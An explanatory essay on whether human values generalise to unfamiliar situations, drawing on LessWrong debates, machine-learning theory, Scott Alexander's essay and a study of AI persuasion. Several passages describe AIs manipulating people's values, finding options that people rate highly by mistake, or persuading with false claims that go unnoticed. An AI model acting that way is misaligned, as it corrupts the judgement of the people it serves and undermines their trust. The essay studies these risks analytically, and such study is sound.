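# Do human values carry over to new situations, or collapse into simple ideologies?

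## What it means for values to generalise

People learn their values from a limited range of experience, such as one family, a few schools and workplaces, and the arguments going on in one country during one lifetime. Values generalise when they still lead a person to good judgements in situations unlike any in that experience. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers study whether this happens, and some of the AI researchers hope to use human judgement to guide machines far more capable than people. Writers on the question fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that human values fail in unfamiliar situations. Others hold that people extend their values by living through new situations and learning from them. A third camp thinks that people reduce their values to simple systems of belief and take their answers from those.

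Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from machine learning, where the problem is easier to state.

### Out of distribution

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose engineers train one on several thousand photographs of cutlery, in which every fork has three, four or five tines, by adjusting its internal numbers until it labels nearly all of them correctly. After training, they show it a fork with six tines. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on AI safety, uses forks like this to illustrate near misses. The six-tined fork resembles those in the training photographs in material, overall shape, lighting and camera angle, but falls outside their range on the one dimension that matters, the number of tines. The classifier is quite likely to mislabel it, and even a person might wonder whether it is really a fork. Such a case is *out of distribution*,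 meaning it is unlike the range of cases from which a mind or model learned.

Suppose a program learns to recognise forks from photographs. The rules "a handle and tines" and "a handle and three to five tines" both fit every fork in the training photographs. They give different results only for forks the program hasn't seen, so the choice between them has to come from the learner's own biases. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, cite a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible distributions, and without prior knowledge, no statistical learner generalises better than any other.

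Mathematicians can offer guarantees for the easier case, where new inputs resemble old ones. The "probably approximately correct" framework assumes that training cases are drawn at random from some distribution P. Given enough of them and a suitable class of models, the trained model's error on new cases from P will be below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee does not hold if the new cases come from a different distribution Q, and Ilievski and colleagues report that no other guarantee replaces it in the general case.

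Good results on familiar cases can completely hide a failure to generalise. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), two psychologists who compare human and machine generalisation, give the example of a network that "recognises" cows by the green background behind them. It would fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe an experiment in which Vermaercke and colleagues trained humans and rats to sort objects by weighing two features together. With enough practice, the two species did equally well. On new objects, the rats' performance held roughly steady, while the humans' dropped substantially. Thalmann and Schulz interpret this as a sign that people rely too heavily on simple rules.

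Applying any of this to a person's values is difficult. An engineer can freeze a network and store its training set, but nobody can freeze a person or list everything that person has learned from. Ilievski and colleagues point out that human generalisation draws on a lifetime of experience, and that some of the common sense behind it may come from evolution. Testing also affects what it measures, because someone who spends an hour on a strange moral problem begins to learn from it. Most moral cases, unlike forks, also lack labels that everyone accepts.

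### Three tests

Because people keep learning, "do human values generalise?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Generalising in advance* means making good judgements about a new kind of case before any experience of it has changed the judge, though the judge may think hard about it first. This is the nearest human counterpart to testing a frozen network. Outside morality, people sometimes do this impressively. Thalmann and Schulz describe work by Jagadish and colleagues in which participants learned two patterns of reward separately, one rising in a straight line and one going up and down at regular intervals. When participants then faced the sum of the two, they did remarkably well on the first trial. In open-ended settings, this may be too much to expect, at least of machines. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that such settings will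 always produce shifts in distribution, and that engineers cannot deal with the resulting uncertainty by fixing a "universally correct" reward function (the formula that scores a machine's behaviour) at the start.

*Generalising by learning* means coming to judge a new kind of case well after meeting it and adjusting to it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until 2008, when he let a team waterboard him and afterwards called it torture. He must have known beforehand that it was dreadful, since that is why interrogators use it, but the description had not moved him as the experience did. If his later view is better, he generalised by learning after failing to do so in advance.

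An *endorsed judgement* is one that the person would still accept after informed and careful reflection. Someone can learn to judge a new kind of case well by the standards of everyone around her, yet still make judgements that she would not endorse in this sense. For example, a content moderator may at first have no idea what to do with a new kind of faked video. Three months later she sorts these videos quickly and consistently, under rules that she, her employer and most users accept. Then she reads accounts by the people whose faces appear in the videos, thinks about them for some weeks, and concludes that both the rules and her own judgements were wrong.

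That example works only because something other than her own reflection determined what counted as judging "well" during those three months. If her reflection sets the standard from the start, she never learned to judge well, and anyone who passes the learning test has automatically reached an endorsed judgement.

A 2025 disagreement on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, depended partly on the difference between these tests. John David Pressman, who writes about AI, denied that humans generalise their values out of distribution. A defender of mind uploading replied that they do so when the new situation arrives.

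### Three standards of correctness

Calling a generalisation correct requires a standard, and there are at least three in use.

One standard is moral fact, by which a judgement is correct if it matches the truth about what is right or valuable, whatever anybody thinks. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, sketches two ways this could work. There might be facts about what everyone should want, which most advanced species eventually discover and come to share. Or most intelligent beings might have a part of the mind that can discover such facts and find them motivating but never gains full control, so that they end up with a mix of shared moral values and idiosyncratic ones. One difficulty is explaining where the facts get their authority. Many people have answered that moral principles are God's commands, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy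 notes, Plato had already asked why God's commands should be authoritative. Another difficulty is practical, since nobody has a list of the moral facts to check judgements against.

Another standard is the person's own informed reflection. A judgement is correct if the person would still hold it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and thinking carefully. Philosophers call this end state *reflective equilibrium*. The standard fits how people handle new cases, if *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is right that philosophy is core to how they decide to extend their concepts and practices to new contexts. But it gives an answer only if reflection eventually settles. Wei Dai takes seriously the possibility that it doesn't, and that where a person ends up depends on the order in which they met the arguments, or on whether they had a cup of coffee first. In that case,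 several different answers would be correct for the same person by this standard. He also considers a mixed possibility, in which there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences. Someone could then reflect carefully and reach a stable view, but still have made a mistake in how they formed their preferences.

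The remaining standard is the present values of whoever is judging. People use it constantly, often without noticing, because those are the values they have. Its weakness came up in a LessWrong discussion of a post by Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who favours building computer copies of people. Wyeth remarked that "we usually endorse the way that our values change over time". A commenter replied that this was about 70% tautology, since people value what they now value, and 20% a habit of justifying past decisions. The commenter attributed only the last 10% to real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change if asked in advance. These numbers are a guess, but the distinction is a good one. *Value drift* is a change in values that the person would not have endorsed beforehand, so asking only the later self cannot reveal it.

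Whether someone's values have generalised well can depend on the standard used to judge them. Suppose an ancient Egyptian priest arrives in a modern city, lives there for ten years and stops making offerings to Ra. His new neighbours, judging by their present values, would say that he has adapted well. His old colleagues at the temple would say that he has lost his values altogether. If the standard is his own reflection, the answer depends on whether he would stand by the change after understanding both worlds. And if there are moral facts, both the neighbours and the colleagues could be mistaken.

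Wei Dai pointed out to Wyeth that the verdict on computer copies of people shifts in the same way. If a person's real values are whatever they would settle on after reflection, running a copy of their mind may be the only way to find out what those values are. If instead there are facts about how to turn intuitions into preferences, a copy might lack the philosophical ability to discover them, or might not care to try. Wyeth replied that the reflection view is basically right, though he doubted that even one person would always settle on a single set of values. He does not believe in "correct" values.

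### Wei Dai's computer game

The tests are easier to compare on a single case, and Wei Dai supplied one in another LessWrong discussion. A commenter had argued that gut instinct is what protects people from their own reflection: a grand theory of society says that a whole class of people must die to usher in a golden age, and the gut says no. Wei Dai replied that gut instincts come from a very narrow set of data, so nobody should trust them outside it. He asked readers to imagine someone playing a game on a very powerful future computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Is it acceptable for the player to:

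- shut the game down?
- shut it down after saving its state?
- save its state and shut it down, with no plan ever to resume?
- shut it down unsaved, if a pseudorandom seed (a starting number from which the program regenerates the same events) could recreate the creatures, and does it matter whether the player means to recreate them?
- shut down this copy, if every run of the game produces the same creatures and plenty of other copies are running around the galaxy, some of them forever?
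- shut down one of two copies on the same computer, with identical creatures in each?

He also asked what the player owes the creatures in general, such as whether to prevent their suffering or give them happier lives than they would naturally have. Refusing to shut anything down is risky too, because if shutting down is fine, refusing could waste a lot of computing power that might have done more good elsewhere.

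The first question is whether the player can answer in advance. People formed their intuitions about killing in a world where death is permanent, nobody can pause a life, and each person exists once. Wei Dai's questions remove these features one at a time, which makes the creatures rather like the fork with six tines. Shutting down a saved game looks like putting someone under anaesthetic, but shutting it down for good also looks like murder, and people never had to choose between the two comparisons in ordinary life.

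One participant instead proposed a principle borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is irreversibly destroying something unique. The listed cases are quick to settle under it. Shutting the game down without saving it is wrong, saving it first is fine if there is some chance of resuming it, and identical copies are expendable when resources are short. Wei Dai replied with a case in which two creatures live on two isolated computers, and one can blow up the other's machine for a small reward. As he reads the principle, it gives that creature no reason to hold back, because the creature never had access to the knowledge it would be destroying. If the creature could read the other's experiences, and the other were suffering terribly with no end in sight, the principle would count against ending the suffering. The participant answered that the principle was never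 meant to cover every imaginable case. That is reasonable, but generalising in advance would require covering cases no one has imagined. Wei Dai tentatively thought that shutting the game down is probably acceptable only if the creatures' remaining lives hold more bad experience than good and their value to society does not make up the difference, though he said he was really unsure.

Generalising by learning looks more promising for some of the questions than for others. A player who keeps the game running for a year can find out whether the creatures show distress and whether they carry on as before when she reloads them, so her judgements about saving and resuming might well improve. But deleting an identical copy looks the same to her whether or not it was a terrible thing to do. If she has deleted a hundred copies and no longer feels uneasy, she may have learned that duplicates don't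 matter or just got used to deleting them, so her calm isn't evidence either way. Learning this way may also harm the creatures she deletes while she is still working it out.

To reach an endorsed judgement, the player would need the best available evidence on whether the creatures feel anything, the strongest arguments on each side, and time to reflect. She might then keep her view about saved games but drop her view about copies. If reflection diverges in the way Wei Dai fears, she might reach opposite conclusions about copies depending on which argument she heard first.

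Suppose she settles on the view that duplicates are expendable, and deletes one. She judged correctly by the standard of her own reflection. If there are moral facts, whether she was right depends on whether the same experience counts twice when it happens twice, and nobody knows how to check that. Two onlookers judging by their present values may disagree, one horrified and the other not.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still lists distributional shifts as a source of human safety problems. For example, AI might give people power, including power over vast virtual environments. He writes that this power could corrupt their values, or perhaps reveal what those values already were.

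### Ideologies, attractors and uploads

An *ideology* is a connected set of moral and political beliefs that shapes what its holders think about many issues. Someone with firm views on property or animals may classify the creatures in the game before looking at them. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning biased toward the conclusion a person wants to reach. A player who needs the computer for something else, for example, has a motive to conclude that the creatures aren't sentient.

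An *attractor* is a state towards which many different starting points move and in which they tend to stay, as marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl end up at the bottom. If human values collapse into simple ideologies, then those ideologies are attractors. Calling an attractor *predictable* is a stronger claim, because it means that someone can name the attractor beforehand. An observer who waits to see whether people facing an unfamiliar issue become libertarians, socialists or religious conservatives can call any outcome an attractor, so the claim can't be proved wrong. To make a real prediction, the observer has to name the end state first, include people who start with very different views, and state what outcome would refute the prediction.

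Psychologists can meet this requirement on a small scale. Thalmann and Schulz report that when people learn a quadratic relation between two quantities, they tend to approximate it with a straight line. An experimenter who knows this can predict a straight line before the participant arrives. Moral and political beliefs may be harder to predict.

An *upload* is a working computer emulation of a particular person's brain; none exists. An *augmented mind* is a human mind made much more capable by biological or technical means. Either would start from human values and then live in conditions that no human has learned from. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) uses the thought experiment of scanning a brain and running a faster copy to argue that a more capable mind could, in principle, share a person's values. He argues that a true simulation would keep behaving like the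 person out of distribution because the same brain would be handling the new tasks. In practice, he proposes training a program from scratch to imitate a person, using records of the person's actions and brain activity, until it works as an emulation. Wyeth accepts that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, and that a copy would tend to drift from the original without deliberate countermeasures.

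## The case that human values fail in new situations

John David Pressman's case against human values starts from the everyday observation that people often dislike new things at first and come to like them later. He made the case in a 2025 LessWrong exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. The exchange followed Pressman's *JDP Reviews IABIED* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

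### Pressman's argument from exposure

For Pressman, something counts as out of distribution if a model can't respond to it properly until someone updates the model, even if the updated model then copes. He argues roughly as follows:

1. People often meet new things that their existing values imply they should like, such as the phonograph or rock music, and react badly to them.
2. The bad reaction fades with repeated exposure.
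3. So the mind had to change before it could respond well.
4. So its values, as they stood, did not reach even as far as the phonograph.

Pressman further argues that if values don't generalize that far, they won't generalize far enough to constrain a superhuman planner, and neither would an uploaded person's judgement.

Pressman's argument is about whether people's values generalise to a new thing before they meet it. He says in step 2 that people adjust after they meet it, but he doesn't try to show that their later liking is a judgement they endorse.

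Step 1 is the hardest to establish. To show that people's values implied they should like the phonograph, Pressman needs a way to learn what those values were other than asking people at the time. He gives two explanations for why people change their minds, mere exposure and having had time to benefit, and only the second really supports this step. Suppose a woman in 1900 loves good singing, dislikes the phonograph, and changes her mind when it lets her hear a tenor who will never visit her town. Her old values already gave her a reason to like it, and she failed to see it. But suppose she likes it only because it has been in her parlour for a year. Then she might have come to like almost anything put there, and her old values may have implied nothing about phonographs. Pressman partly concedes this, because he suspects that in these cases people add new values more than they extend old ones.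 If so, their old values gave no answer, rather than a wrong one.

His examples are also one-sided. Surgeons took up ether anaesthesia within months of its first public demonstration in 1846, and few patients needed years of exposure to see its value. Pressman can reply that his argument only requires failures to be common, but he gives no count of them. Tastes in music may also be a poor guide to moral judgement, though he does mention a moral case, the American founders who claimed liberty for themselves and kept slaves.

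Pressman thinks people take time to accept a new thing mostly because they recoil from it and their brains then quietly update, perhaps during sleep, rather than because they need time to think. Language models often do better when they reason at length before answering, but he thinks a current model would fail to manage the same change by reasoning alone, with its internal numbers fixed. The distinction matters because someone judging a new thing in advance can think for as long as she likes, so needing more thought would not show that her values fail to generalise. An experiment could test this by describing a new thing to people who have never met it, then giving half of them a month to think about it and the other half a month to live with it. If only the second half came to accept it, Pressman would be right about that thing.

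He believes that human values form a pattern with more and less reasonable continuations, and that something other than a human mind could in principle work out the reasonable ones. He denies only that an individual person will do so reliably without changing.

Mowshowitz called Pressman's claim "far closer to true" than its negation, though not strictly true, and said that people think they generalise in ways they very much don't. But he rejected Pressman's view that the claim is trivial, and he suspected that the two of them understood it differently, in ways that could matter to an argument built on it. He was probably right, because Pressman's sentence could mean either that people judge new things badly at first or that their values give them no guidance about new things. The phonograph example supports the first reading much better than the second.

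### Wei Dai's analogy with machine learning

Wei Dai had reached a similar view in 2018 by comparing human minds with machine-learned systems. Such systems have trouble with distributional shift and with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make a model go wrong. For example, researchers got a classifier to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise too faint for a person to see. Wei Dai pointed out that a human mind is partly made of modules that learn from data, and that evolution put them together with little foresight. He saw no reason to expect the parts that judge value to be free of the same weaknesses.

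He argued that even AIs trying to help could expose those weaknesses. They might give people so much power so quickly that people's moral development can't keep up, and their values then give "essentially random answers". They might invent things that some part of human motivation can't resist, as some people already can't resist video games. An AI trying to find out what a person most wants would search for the options she rates highest, and it could find some that she rates highly by mistake. Someone might also ask an AI for moral arguments and get one that is wrong but extremely convincing.

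Deliberate manipulation worries him more. Machine learning works well when success is easy to measure, and an attacker can easily measure it by checking whether the target has accepted the intended values or begun to act in the attacker's interest. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to score that. People could protect themselves by refusing all outside contact, but they would also lose the conversations through which their own views might improve. Someone who only wants to maximise the glory of his god can have his AI block every message that might change his mind, but someone who is unsure what is right needs those conversations.

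The analogy changed how Wei Dai pictured human error. He had thought of people as like buggy software, which misbehaves in rare cases. He now thinks that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly all around it. The analogy gives a reason to expect some failures, but it can't by itself establish how small the sensible region is, and the dispute depends on that size.

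An AI safety researcher who replied to Wei Dai thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know and don't know, so they should often notice when an input is strange. The researcher expected quick moral intuitions to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments but saw no clear reason to expect this of careful reasoning. People have used explicit reasoning to move far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from.

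Wei Dai accepted part of this. He thought explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the small minority who are especially good at it. Until then it often goes wrong, and a persuasive bad argument misleads it in roughly the way the noise misleads the panda classifier. He also agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and sometimes a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. The check may be good enough against other people most of the time, though he suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it had failed. He doubted that it would hold against something much better at searching for weaknesses.

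The researcher then mentioned that adversarial examples made for one deep-learning model tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several models mostly doesn't protect against them. This seems to support Wei Dai's view, because a second check adds much only if it fails on different inputs from the first. Intuition and reasoning may differ more than two neural networks do, but they developed in the same brain from the same experience, so they may still fail in the same situations.

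Another commenter asked how values could be wrong about anything when they are themselves the standard, since a person either has an opinion about an alien situation or is indifferent to it. Wei Dai had no formal answer, but he said that values people learned as children about familiar situations, or can justify philosophically, seem less arbitrary than a preference caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A random guess about an alien situation is more like the preference caused by the cosmic ray. This reply works if the standard is the person's own informed reflection, because she can later reject the guess, but not if the standard is whatever she values now, because the guess is then one of her values like any other.

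A third reader argued that either people can never identify the situations where their values misfire, so nobody could fix the problem, or they can, so their full set of values never misfired in the first place. This leaves out the most ordinary possibility, that people notice too late. A man who regrets spending six years on a game has identified the misfire, but only after losing the six years.

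### Whether persuasion corrupts values

Some experimental evidence now bears on Wei Dai's worry about convincing bad arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

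The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. Of participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

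In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

This shows that AIs can beat experts at changing what people say and, when small sums of money are involved, what they do. But the experiments fall well short of showing that AIs can corrupt someone's values, for three reasons.

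The participants mostly changed their minds about policies. If someone learns that a policy would save more lives than she thought and then supports it, her values may have stayed the same. Informed reflection would require changes like this. To detect value drift, the researchers would have had to ask participants beforehand what changes they would endorse, and they didn't.

The AIs' advantage also came from the length and speed of their replies. They wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasive effect very well. These AIs seem to have won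 by doing more of what good debaters do, whereas an adversarial example works by exploiting some peculiarity in the system it fools.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment's effect on donations had also disappeared. Since attitudes mostly drifted back in under a year, the conversations don't seem to have rewritten people's values, although we can't tell from one conversation what hundreds would do.

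One finding does support Wei Dai. False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. The researcher who objected to Wei Dai's analogy was counting on people to notice, through explicit reasoning, when something is off. Participants mostly didn't, even though the questions were about familiar British policy and the attack wasn't unusually clever. But they couldn't look things up at leisure or consult a friend during the conversation, so the result is better evidence about quick judgement than about careful reflection.

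Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, but think it wrong to brainwash people into obedience. In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), Stuart Armstrong asks what they should think if persuasion becomes so strong that such a conversation could brainwash someone. People formed their views on free discussion in a world where nobody could overwhelm most others in ten minutes, so this case is out of distribution for the values they would use to judge it. The AIs in these experiments are still far from being that persuasive.

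### Moral views that agree until the extremes

The argument so far has been about how one person's values can fail. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a failure that can occur even if everyone applies their values exactly as they learned them.

Alexander begins with a statistical point from the LessWrong writer Thrasymachus, that grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Happiness seems to work the same way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say whether their lives are meaningful. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic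 pain, and can't learn from these which of the measures the word refers to. Two people could therefore agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier, including whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and not discover that they mean slightly different things by the word until someone asks them to compare Costa Rica and Finland.

He thinks morality has the same structure, with worse consequences. Nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people judge moral systems partly by whether they get such cases right. Taken to extremes, the systems lead to very different outcomes. His examples are jokes, but he means the point seriously. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, fills the universe with rats on heroin, a religious morality has everyone singing praises forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and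 a morality of strict rules makes everyone a libertarian. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, one going to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. Passengers on the shared stretch don't need to know which line they are on.

The disagreement can also arise within one person. Alexander says that his own intuitions amount to following all the lines at once, which he can't do after they split. Every destination seems repugnant to him because it is so far from the others. This is a problem for endorsed judgement as well as for generalising in advance. Pressman's listener can get used to the phonograph, but more thought about the extreme cases may only make it clearer to Alexander that he can't have everything he wanted.

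He says that this is a problem only for people like him, who think that morality depends on what humans mean by it, and that someone who believes in moral facts can just do what is right. That seems too generous, because a believer in moral facts still has to find out what they are. If her evidence is her intuitions, they were formed in the same familiar situations as everyone else's.

Several readers noticed that the train map doesn't match the opening statistics. One objected that the man with the strongest grip still has a very strong arm, whereas Alexander's moral systems end up diametrically opposed. Alexander had already made much the same point in the essay. He doubted that moral systems "form an ellipse", the shape that closely related measurements make on a scatter plot, because a religious person would find a universe of drugged nervous tissue abominable rather than second best.

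### How much the extremes cost

Suppose every option has a score on each of two standards of value, X and Y. The scores are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r = 0.9. If someone picks the best of N independent options by X, how much does she lose as measured by Y?

Write m(N) for the expected highest score among N options on either standard. The option she picks scores m(N) on X, on average. Under a joint normal distribution, an option that scores x on X scores rx on Y, on average, so her choice scores r × m(N) on Y. Choosing by Y would have given her m(N). Her expected loss is therefore

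(1 − r) × m(N).

| Options, N | Expected best score, m(N) | Expected loss on Y when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 0.61 |

The loss grows very slowly, because m(N) never exceeds √(2 ln N). Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 0.16 standard deviations to the loss, and losing one full standard deviation would take about 10²³ options. Her choice's average score on Y keeps rising as options are added. From a million options, she picks one that scores about 4.38 on average, which beats all but about six in a million. However many options there are, she gets 90% of the best available score on average.

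One of Alexander's readers remarked that the tip of an ellipse looks round if you zoom in far enough, which is nearly right. Among options that score above 3 on X, the correlation between X and Y drops to about 0.48, so the ranking at the top becomes unreliable, and Finland and Costa Rica can easily swap places. But those options still average 2.95 on Y. Under these assumptions, a powerful optimiser following a slightly wrong standard would produce a future somewhat worse than the best one but far better than a typical one.

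A catastrophe would follow only from a different assumption, and there are two obvious candidates. The first is that the correlation does not hold among unfamiliar options. If r is 0.9 for ordinary options but 0 for the million that only a very powerful optimiser could bring about, her choice is average by Y, and she loses the whole 4.86. If r is −0.9 for those million, her choice scores −4.38, close to the worst available.

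The second is heavier tails, meaning that enormous scores turn up far more often than in a normal distribution. Suppose X equals Y plus an error. The error is zero for 9,999 options in every 10,000, and for the rest it comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 48.4. The overall correlation is still 0.9. With 1,000 options, there is usually no error among them, and the average loss is only about 0.15. With a million, about a hundred options have errors. The highest score on X almost certainly belongs to one of them, and its score on Y is close to average, so she loses about 4.8 standard deviations.

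Alexander assumes the first. His train lines go to opposite ends of the map, rather than drifting a little apart at the top. Wei Dai seems to assume some of each. Values that give random answers outside a small region have a correlation of about zero there, and an AI that searches for the options people rate highest, and finds their mistakes, is like the chooser with her million options and hundred errors. Pressman's argument is closest to the zero-correlation case, since he thinks people's existing values don't settle new cases, though the phonograph example suggests that those values sometimes give the wrong answer first.

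None of the three offers a way to test which assumption is true, and agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence. In the example with rare errors, someone who checked 1,000 options would find that X and Y agree on all of them about nine times out of ten.

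## The case that people extend their values by learning

The critic who replied to Pressman accepted most of his facts, including that people don't arrive at values they endorse for radically new situations until they have experienced them. But he thought Pressman had misdescribed what this means. People fail to generalise *in advance*, he said, but do generalise when the situation arises. A network with fixed internal numbers can't do that, but a person keeps learning, so he would count the view she reaches after a year with the phonograph as her values generalising.

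The author was almost certainly Cole Wyeth. The author mentioned wondering whether alignment is "just uploading with more steps", and Wyeth published *Alignment as uploading with more steps* the same year. Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on sequential decision theory, the study of agents that act, see what happens and act again. This may be why he describes a person as "an online learning algorithm".

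Wyeth and Pressman draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same facts. Pressman distrusts an upload because a mind has to change before it judges well. Wyeth thinks this is a reason to copy the whole mind, including its ability to change.

Wyeth also answered Pressman's example of the American founders who kept slaves. Wyeth argued that either they didn't really value freedom for everyone, in which case their values were bad by our standards but hadn't failed to generalise, or they hadn't thought about the freedom of Africans seriously and with the right information, in which case more thought would have helped. This defence is too easy, because whatever people do, someone can say afterwards that they never held the value or hadn't thought enough about it. Thomas Jefferson doesn't fit either description well, since he wrote that slavery was wrong and still owned more than 600 people over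 his lifetime.

The definition has a similar problem. If any change that follows experience counts as generalising, then a man who joins a cult and learns to love its leader has generalised his values. Wyeth presumably wouldn't accept that, and his use of "endorsed" suggests he would judge the change by whether the man endorses it on reflection. But then he has to show that experience tends to lead people to judgements they would endorse, which calling them learners doesn't do.

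### What a learner can guarantee

In *online learning*, a learner makes a series of decisions and adjusts after each one. Computer scientists have proved that such a learner can do well without any forecast of what is coming.

Suppose a woman moves to a country whose customs she doesn't know. Each day for T days, she must follow one of N possible rules of conduct. She gives each rule a starting weight of 1, and each morning she chooses a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight. In the evening she finds out how badly every rule would have done that day, as a loss between 0 and 1. She then multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that rule's loss and η is a small number that controls how fast she learns.

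Her *regret*, in the technical sense, is

(her total loss) − (the total loss of the best fixed rule over the same days).

The best fixed rule is the one that she would have chosen on the first day if she had known all the losses in advance. With a suitable η, her expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N).

The proof puts a lower and an upper limit on the final sum of the weights. Her total expected loss is L, and the best rule's total loss is L\*. The best rule ends with a weight of e^(−ηL\*), so the sum is at least that. The sum starts at N, and a standard inequality shows that it ends no larger than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Combining the two limits gives L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound.

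With 1,000 rules and 10,000 days (about 27 years), η is about 0.074, so a rule with the worst possible loss on a given day loses about 7% of its weight. The bound is √(5,000 × 6.91), or about 186 in total and 0.019 a day. If she started with a million rules, the bound would rise only to 263.

| Days, T | Bound on total regret, N = 1,000 | Bound per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.19 |
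| 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.0019 |

This guarantee, unlike the "probably approximately correct" one, makes no assumption about where the cases come from. It holds even if an enemy chooses the losses every day, as long as he doesn't know which rule her random draw will select. Wyeth had this in mind when he said that "out of distribution" barely makes sense for an online learner.

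But the first row of the table supports Pressman. No one can lose more than 1 in a day, so a bound of 1.86 doesn't limit her loss on the first day. The bound only becomes informative on the fourth day. A learner therefore has strong mathematical assurance that she will judge well on average over a long series of cases, as long as she keeps seeing her losses, but no assurance that she will judge well in advance.

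### Where the losses come from

In the mathematics, the learner is given the losses each evening. For values, something in a person's life has to supply them, and the obvious candidates are her own regret in the everyday sense, other people's complaints, and reflection.

Everyday regret is useful, but it tends to fade. If people get used to whatever they do often, the recorded loss of any rule falls the longer someone follows it, and she may settle on the rule she happened to start with. Complaints have the advantage of coming from other people, but only some of those affected can make them. A pig farmer's neighbours can complain about the smell, but his pigs can't complain about how he treats them. If he learns only from complaints, he will get better at satisfying the neighbours without learning to treat the pigs better.

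When he reflects, he can take the pigs into account. But he is using the same mind that made the choice, so an error in how he thinks about animals can distort both his decision and his later assessment of it. Reflecting also takes effort, and nothing forces him to do it every evening.

The learner in the proof also finds out how every rule would have done, including the ones she didn't follow. People usually see only the results of what they did, which makes learning slower but not impossible. If she has two options each day and sees only the loss of the one she takes, the standard bound rises from 186 to about 526. Delay also slows learning. If each loss arrives 99 days late, she can run 100 separate copies of the method in rotation, each using one day in every hundred, and the bound becomes ten times the original 186, or about 0.19 a day. Parents who learn in their sixties how their choices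 affected their children are in a much worse position.

The bound compares the learner only with the best rule she started with. If all thousand of the farmer's rules ignore the pigs, the best of them does too, so he can have zero regret while treating the pigs terribly.

Mistakes that can't be undone are a more serious problem. Suppose that on the first day a learner must pull one of two levers, and can't tell them apart. One does nothing. The other loses her one point that day and every day afterwards, whatever she does later. She has a 50% chance of pulling the wrong lever, so her expected loss over 10,000 days is 5,000 points. If she had followed a rule that identified the safe lever, she would have lost nothing. No method of learning can reduce the expected loss, because she can find out which lever is safe only by pulling one, and she can't reverse the effect.

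Regret, as defined, leaves out almost all of this loss. It compares her losses with those of other rules on the days as they actually went. After she pulls the wrong lever, every rule loses 1 a day, so her regret is only 1.

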